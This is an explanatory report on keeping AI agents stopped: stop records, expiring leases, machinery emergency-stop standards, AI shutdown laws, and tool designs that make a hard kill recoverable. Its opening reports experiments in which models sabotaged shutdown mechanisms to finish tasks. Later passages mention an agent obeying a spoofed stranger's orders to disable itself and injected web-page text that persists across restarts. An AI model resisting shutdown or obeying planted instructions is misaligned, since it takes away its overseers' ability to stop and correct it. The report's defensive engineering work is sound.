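An agent with full access to the database could itself delete the record while clearing what look like leftover locks, without trying to avoid a shutdown. Some models have interfered more directly. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. He adds that the situations were artificial. In a benchmark of more realistic ones, the rate for resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehavior tested.

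Giving the agent's account read-only access to stop records guards against both accidental and deliberate erasure. When an authorized person ends a stop, the tool should add a new entry with that person's name and leave the original in place, so investigators can later see both.

The ability to create a stop record also needs protection. Perez describes a deployed agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges on a stranger's orders. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. If a stop tool accepts such orders, an attacker can use it to turn off a company's agents.

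### A right to run that lapses

A company can also require the agent to hold a lease to run, so that it may act only while a control service keeps renewing its permission. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the service renews it every 20 seconds unless it finds a stop record. If an operator orders a stop, or a network failure cuts the agent off from the service, the permission runs out within a minute, even if no kill signal reaches the agent.

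Something outside the agent has to enforce the time limit, because an agent that freezes may resume after its lease has expired. The payment gateway can refuse requests made with expired permissions, or a watchdog program on the agent's machine can kill the process when the lease runs out.

The drawback of leases is false stops. With a 60-second lease renewed every 20 seconds, an agent normally has at least 40 seconds left, so it can keep running through a control service outage shorter than that. An outage of more than a minute stops every agent, although nobody ordered it. With a one-hour lease renewed every 20 minutes, agents can keep running through outages of up to 40 minutes, but a stop order may take an hour to take effect. In that hour, an agent that charges one customer every ten seconds could make 360 more charges, compared with six under the 60-second lease.

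If the billing agent is safe to resume, a false stop only delays it. But if the travel agent is stopped after paying for a flight and before booking a hotel, it may lose the last room. Short leases therefore suit tasks that can safely be left unfinished, at least for a while.

A lapsed lease alone doesn't keep an agent off, because the control service may renew it as soon as the network recovers, so the company still needs a stop record. The lease adds a way to stop agents that the operator can't contact.

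Perez discusses proposals to build a similar limit into AI chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorization. He notes that the limit's value depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. If a program renews every authorization automatically, the chips keep running until someone intervenes, much as they do now, and a person who has to approve each renewal may start doing so out of habit.

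### The rule for emergency stops on machines

Makers of industrial machinery already have rules for keeping a stopped machine off. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), sets these requirements:

- One human action triggers the stop, which overrides the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person.
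- The stop holds until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command has any effect on the stopped operations.
- The reset does not start the machine. It only allows someone to start it.

"systemctl stop" does not meet the rule on start commands because an ordinary start command still works afterward. "systemctl mask" comes closer, as does a stop record that every starter checks.

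Separating the reset from the start matters for agents too. Suppose 400 billing jobs queue up during a stop. If clearing the stop record immediately released them, the agent might charge 400 customers before anyone noticed that some jobs still had the wrong prices. With a separate start command, an operator can clear the record, review the queue and then start the agent. ISO also requires a machine's instructions to include an inspection before the reset. For the billing agent, that inspection would cover the prices, any charges with unknown outcomes, and whether the payment company has deleted any idempotency keys.

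Under the standard, a worker should be able to press the button without first weighing the consequences, so the designer has to ensure in advance that stopping creates no new hazard. Few agents meet this requirement. For example, an operator who kills an agent between two bookings can leave a traveler with only half of a trip booked.

Designers use a risk assessment to choose between two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. Category 1 might suit a heavy drum that would coast for minutes without power but whose motor can brake it in seconds. Perez gives the more extreme case of a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can itself cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release.

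A hard kill resembles a category 0 stop, and the short drain that Candea and colleagues used on eBid resembles category 1. In a category 1 stop for an agent, the harness would block new actions, allow a fixed time to record any pending reply, and then kill the process. Category 0 is better for an agent that is charging the wrong prices, because every further charge does harm. If an agent is waiting for a hotel's confirmation number, a few more seconds could save a lot of work later. After either kind of stop, the agent must stay off.

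The standard also warns that an emergency stop doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start, so someone who reaches into a machine to repair it needs another safeguard. Likewise, a person repairing the billing database by hand would be wise to revoke the agent's credentials rather than rely on the stop record alone.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. According to Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, the Act neither defines a safe state nor specifies who may order the halt and on what evidence. If the billing agent halts after charging B but before recording the payment, for example, the safety of that state depends on whether B will lose service at midnight. Article 14 also requires only that the system can be halted,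 so a system that restarts a minute later could still comply.

In October 2026, Perez published a survey of forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. He found binding requirements on stopping in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four cover actions such as suspending a service or revoking a license to use a system.

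Vietnam's law divides responsibility more completely than the other national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can require them to suspend it. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is in charge.

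None of the forty instruments fully sets out when operation may resume, who may authorize it or what evidence that person needs. The survey may not cover every AI law. It also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, and some of those laws have their own rules for suspending a permit. The survey therefore shows a gap only in the main AI-specific rules.

The rules also tend to be written as if someone can stop an AI system in one place. Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and no instrument in the survey provides for halting an agent at several of them together. If a cloud company shuts down only the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere.

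The United States has no federal law of this kind, but Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days earlier, would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if their operators offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The operators would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

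After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review, whereas many agent protocols accept a bare acknowledgment. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

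The draft has no rule on when a system may resume or what a company would have to repair or prove for the department to lift the order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force, and the request would fail if the department didn't decide within five days. The company could also go to court.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test, so the bill might not have applied to it.

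In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned a separate bill requiring shutdown mechanisms, but there was no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Democrats will control both houses from January. Before the election, President Trump had threatened to veto their legislation, though AI is one of the few areas with support in both parties (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

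On June 12, 2026, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of structured return.

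He proposes that emergency orders specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that a company has met them. The orders would also expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that they were necessary. Expiry would protect companies from a stop that nobody revisits, but it reverses the rule for machinery, where a stop holds until a person resets it. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could legally restart a system that nobody had fixed.

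## Can an agent's tools make a hard kill harmless at every step?

A stop record keeps the billing agent off, but it doesn't determine what happens to a charge that was in progress when the operator killed the agent. That depends largely on how the developer built the charging tool.

### Sorting tools by what a kill can leave

The table sorts tools by what remains if a hard kill comes in the middle of a call.

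| Kind of tool | Example | What a kill during the call can leave | What a restarted agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up B's balance | Nothing | Look it up again |
| Idempotent | Set B's address | The old address or the new one | Set it again, unless someone has changed it since |
| Accepts a key | Charge B's card | A charge without a saved receipt | Repeat the request with the saved key |
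| Staged | Draft an invoice | A draft that nobody has sent | Finish the draft or delete it |
| Compensable | Book a refundable room | A booking whose number the agent never received | Find the booking, then keep or cancel it |
| Irreversible | Send an email through a service without keys | An email that may or may not have gone out | Ask a person, or risk a second email |

Some tools belong to more than one class. An email service that accepts idempotency keys can prevent a duplicate email but can't recall one it has already sent. A tool that runs any command the model writes fits no single class, so the safe choice is for a harness to treat every call to it as irreversible.

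Developers can often move a tool into a safer class. In conference slides from 2026, Munjal recommends that every tool with an effect require an idempotency key, and that tools set a value ("set the quantity to 7") instead of changing it by some amount. Munjal also recommends preconditions, such as a version number that must still match, and a planning step that shows the exact changes before another step applies them.

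Xu reports 100 trials in which the reply to a request was lost or late, and three simple runtimes (programs that run an agent's actions) each sent the request again. Every runtime repeated the action in all 66 trials that added an alert or updated a ticket, although a repeated ticket update could leave the same final value. In the other 34 trials, the request moved a case from one state to the next, and the target rejected the second request because the case had already moved. This precondition prevented a repeat without any key, but the runtimes still couldn't determine whether the action had succeeded.

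### What MCP's labels declare

Tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can carry labels, called annotations, that describe their behavior. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four, along with the values a client should assume if a label is missing:

| Label | What it declares | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
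| idempotentHint | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

Many servers don't label their tools. The defaults treat an unlabeled tool as unsafe, but clients vary in how strictly they apply them. Labels are also only hints. A tool labeled read-only can still delete files, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to distrust labels unless they trust the server.

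Even accurate labels leave out much of what a restarted agent needs to know. None of the four labels shows whether a tool only makes a draft or whether another tool can compensate for it. A tool that takes an idempotency key as an argument can accurately carry idempotentHint, because a repeat call with the same arguments includes the same key. But the label doesn't show how long the server keeps the key.

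MCP has no standard idempotency key. A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client has to resend the call under a new request ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The server therefore can't use the request ID to recognize the repeat, and the tool's developer has to add a key as an ordinary argument.

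The specification does help with temporary data. It recommends that tools that create something like a shopping cart specify how long the server keeps it, for example until 24 hours pass without activity. If a kill leaves a cart behind, the server deletes it when that time is up.

### Saving the intent, sending, and saving the result

For a tool that accepts a key, the harness can handle each action in four steps:

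1. It saves the exact request and its idempotency key, and marks the action "intended".
2. It checks that nobody has ordered a stop, changes the mark to "possibly sent", and waits until the new mark is on disk.
3. It sends the request with the key.
4. It saves the reply and marks the action "finished".

The mark has to change before the request goes out. If a kill comes between steps 2 and 3, the unsent request is marked as possibly sent, which leads only to an unnecessary check or repeat. If the steps were reversed, a kill between them could leave a real charge marked as unsent.

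*Nexus* (Chang and Zhou, 2026) studies a platform that runs agents across cloud servers and users' own devices. The study tested a stop check like the one in step 2 by cancelling a job after three of its 12 stages. With a check before every stage, the job stopped there in all 12 runs. Without one, it always completed all 12 stages, including eight or nine after the platform had acknowledged the cancellation. The platform still listed those jobs as cancelled.

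Recognizing repeats is harder when an agent rewrites its own program, as the AppWorld agents did. Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, identify each call by its place in the program, its parallel branch and how many times it has run there. If the rewritten program reaches a finished call with the same details, it gets the saved result. If the details have changed, the run stops instead of repeating the call or using an outdated result.

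In a live test with six parallel branches, this method needed seven paid calls instead of twelve, but it can block harmless edits. If the model moves a finished call into a helper function, the call's place changes, and the system rejects the program before it spends anything. Jiang and colleagues prove that no local identity of this kind can survive every such move without sometimes matching the wrong call.

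### The billing agent at each kill point

Suppose the billing agent uses the four steps for every action. The payment provider and the company's own database recognize repeated requests, but the email service doesn't. The company can bill customers late, and finance can manage without the summary, but the database must not list a customer who has paid as unpaid. Customer A has already paid, and the database lists the payment.

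| Moment of the kill | What has happened outside | What the harness's record shows | Safe to abandon? | Safe to resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving the intent to charge B | Only A has paid | No entry for B | Yes | Yes |
| After saving the intent | Only A has paid | Intended | Yes | Yes |
| After changing the mark, before sending | Only A has paid | Possibly sent | Yes | Yes, with the same key |
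| After sending, before the reply | B may have paid or may pay later | Possibly sent | No | Yes, with the same key |
| After the reply, before saving it | B has paid | Possibly sent | No | Yes, with the same key |
| After saving the reply, before the database lists B | B has paid | Finished, with a receipt | No | Yes |
| After the database lists C, before the email | All three have paid | No entry for the email | Yes | Yes |
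| While sending the email | Finance may have the email | Possibly sent | Yes | Only if a second email is acceptable |
| After saving the email's result | Everything is done | Finished | Yes | Yes, with nothing left to do |

The same pattern applies to the charges for A and C. Three of the kill points leave B's charge marked "possibly sent", and an operator who reads only that record can't tell which one occurred. So the operator has to assume the task is not safe to abandon, even though B may never have paid.

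A different design could make it safe to kill the agent at any of these points without restarting it. If the payment company reported each charge directly to the company's database, B's payment would appear there even if the agent never ran again.

None of the tools in the table keeps the agent stopped, so a stop record and a fence are still needed. The answers about resuming are correct only until the payment company deletes its idempotency keys.

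### Waiting for a person or risking a repeat

*Agent libOS*, which describes an experimental runtime for agents, uses a similar sequence of preparing, sending and settling. After a crash, its recovery program distinguishes three cases:

- **No saved intent.** The runtime never sent the request, because it always saves the intent first.
- **A saved intent that the runtime definitely didn't send.** Recovery drops the intent and restores any one-time approval or budget set aside for it.
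- **A request that the runtime may have sent.** The outcome is unknown, the approval stays used, and recovery doesn't send the request again.

The runtime never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that an action didn't happen. If a developer has provided a way to look up the action's receipt, recovery can use it to find out what happened. Otherwise the task can show the status "needs attention" and wait for a person.

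*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same rule to permissions. Its gateway accepts a permission for one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. The permission stays used even if the reply is lost. In a test with a simulated target, a retry after a lost reply caused no further request.

Waiting is not always the better choice. Let p be the chance that the first attempt took effect, D the harm of a duplicate, and W the harm of waiting for someone to check. Repeating the action does less expected harm when:

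pD < W

A second summary email is a minor annoyance, so the agent might as well resend it. A second $80 charge is worse, and waiting a few hours may do no harm. p is often hard to estimate, but the comparison can still be easy if D and W differ greatly.

A tool can avoid some of these choices by keeping each result until the agent's platform confirms receiving it. Chang and Zhou tested this with a program that wrote files on a user's computer. When the network lost the results, the platform sent eight write commands a total of 32 times, but the computer wrote each file only once and returned its saved result. They didn't test a crash between writing a file and saving the result.

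### Removing parts of the protocol

Chang and Zhou also tested a crash after an outside effect but before its record. Their agent performed six stages, each of which added a row to an outside service's database. They killed the agent after the service had saved the third row but before the agent's journal had the result. Each setup had six runs:

| Setup | Repeated stages in six runs |
|---|---|
| No journal | 18 |
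| Journal that pauses until the caller orders a retry | 6 |
| Journal that treats the stage as safe to repeat, with a service that ignores keys | 6 |
| Journal that treats the stage as safe to repeat, with a service that recognizes keys | 0 |

The agent repeated all three stages in every run without a journal, but at most the interrupted stage with one. The pause prevented any further action for at least 30 seconds. The caller then ordered a retry without checking whether the interrupted stage had already taken effect, and the stage ran again. Waiting for a person therefore helps only if that person can find out whether the stage took effect.

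The setup with the service that ignored keys shows the danger of a wrong idempotentHint. The runtime relied on the developer's declaration and repeated the stage automatically. All 24 runs still produced the correct final output, so a tester who checked only the output would have missed all 30 repeats.

Xu removed parts of a runtime that saves a ledger of actions, uses keys that the target recognizes and, after a crash, queries the target to find out what happened. He ran 7,513 main trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The counts below are for one operating system, and they differ in size because each measure applies to different faults.

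| Version | Repeated effects | Effects without a final entry in the ledger | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 300 | 0 of 170 | 300 of 300 |
| Without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 200 of 300 |
| Without asking the target | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100, in a separate test of lost or late replies on Linux |

All three versions kept the keys, so they differed in recovery, not in repeats. Xu removed four functions together with the ledger, so we can't tell from the test which of them mattered.

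The full runtime handled about 42 actions per second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest runtime, and three on Windows, compared with 21. It also added about ten kilobytes of storage per action. The Linux rate is fast enough for an agent that waits several seconds for each answer from its model, but it could limit a service that runs thousands of agents.

Saving the extra records can also fail. The full runtime doesn't mark an action as finished until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu made those saves fail, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A full disk could therefore leave many completed actions waiting for someone to review them.

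Both studies are limited as evidence about ordinary use. Chang and Zhou ran each setup six times, and Xu's thousands of trials reused 24 constructed cases against a target he had built himself. The studies show what each part does, but a real payment service may behave differently.

### Killing the agent at every step

A company can test its own agent in the same way:

1. Replace the payment company, the database and the email service with test versions. Each keeps a list of everything it does, which the agent can't change.
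2. Run the billing job once without interruption, and save the lists and the model's answers.
3. Run it again with the same answers, and kill the harness with SIGKILL at the first kill point.
4. Wait for any late requests, then check the lists before restarting anything. This shows whether the task was safe to abandon.
5. Restart the agent, let it finish, and compare the lists with those from the uninterrupted run. This shows whether the task was safe to resume.
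6. Repeat the run, but save a stop record just before the kill. Then trigger every supervisor, scheduler and queue that could start the agent. If the agent stays stopped, the lists gain no new actions.
7. Move to the next kill point.

The billing job makes three charges, writes three database records and sends one email. Each of these seven actions has five kill points: before the harness saves the intent, after it saves the intent, after it changes the mark, after the effect but before the reply, and after the reply but before the harness saves it. That gives 35 kill points and 70 runs. Killing the agent again during recovery, at any of these points, would add at most 1,225 runs. The model's answers are already saved, so there are no model calls to pay for in any of these runs.

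Saved answers keep the runs comparable, but they hide the fact that a restarted model may choose a different action, so the tester should repeat some runs with a live model. Other runs can delay a charge until after the restart, or delete the payment company's keys before the retry. Even then, the test versions behave as the tester expects, so the test won't reveal if the real payment company deletes its keys sooner than documented.

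### What better tools cannot repair

Some services accept no idempotency keys and offer no way to look up past requests. If a kill interrupts a call to one of them, the harness can only wait for a person or risk repeating the call, even if it recorded the planned call beforehand. Even when a service does list past actions, the interrupted one may not appear yet, as LIMBO's late requests showed.

An agent's tools can't undo an irreversible action such as sending an email. Atomix holds the email back until the end of the job, but this only reduces the number of moments when a kill could leave a premature email behind.

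The protocol also doesn't check whether an action is right. When He and Yu deliberately gave their gateway a permissive policy, it authorized an undesirable action. If the billing agent's prices are ten times too high, idempotency keys prevent B from being charged twice, but B still pays the wrong price.

Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three machines and needs at least two. Two agents each get permission to take a different machine out of service. If both do so, only one machine is left running. Single-use permissions don't prevent this, because each agent uses its own permission only once.

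Stopping some tasks partway does more harm than never starting them. Suppose an agent is replacing a shared password on ten servers that connect to one another. If an operator kills the agent after the fifth server, the five with the new password can no longer connect to the five with the old one. Even if every step is idempotent and the task is safe to resume, it isn't safe to abandon at that point. A tool that lets every server accept both passwords until the change is complete would help, but someone has to redesign the task to use it.

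Despite these limits, people may be readier to kill an agent when doing so causes less harm. Candea and colleagues argued much the same about automatic monitors, whose false alarms are tolerable when a microreboot disrupts so little. Similarly, an operator who notices one odd charge could kill an agent that is safe to resume, investigate, and lose little if the charge turns out to be correct. But if a kill might leave a paying customer without service, the operator has a reason to wait for more evidence while the agent keeps charging people.

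However, the evidence from eBid concerns software monitors, and people may hesitate to kill an agent for other reasons, such as having to explain the interruption to a manager. Kills can also become too frequent when they are easy. Each one that interrupts an email or another call without an idempotency key may leave someone to investigate whether the call went through.

Killing an agent safely also doesn't change what it is trying to achieve. *Agent libOS* explicitly doesn't claim to prevent untrusted text, such as instructions hidden in a web page, from changing a model's plan. If such text has misled an agent, a restart that restores the agent's full history also restores the text, and the agent may continue with the same plan. Before restarting it, the operator has to remove the text or take away the permissions the plan depends on.
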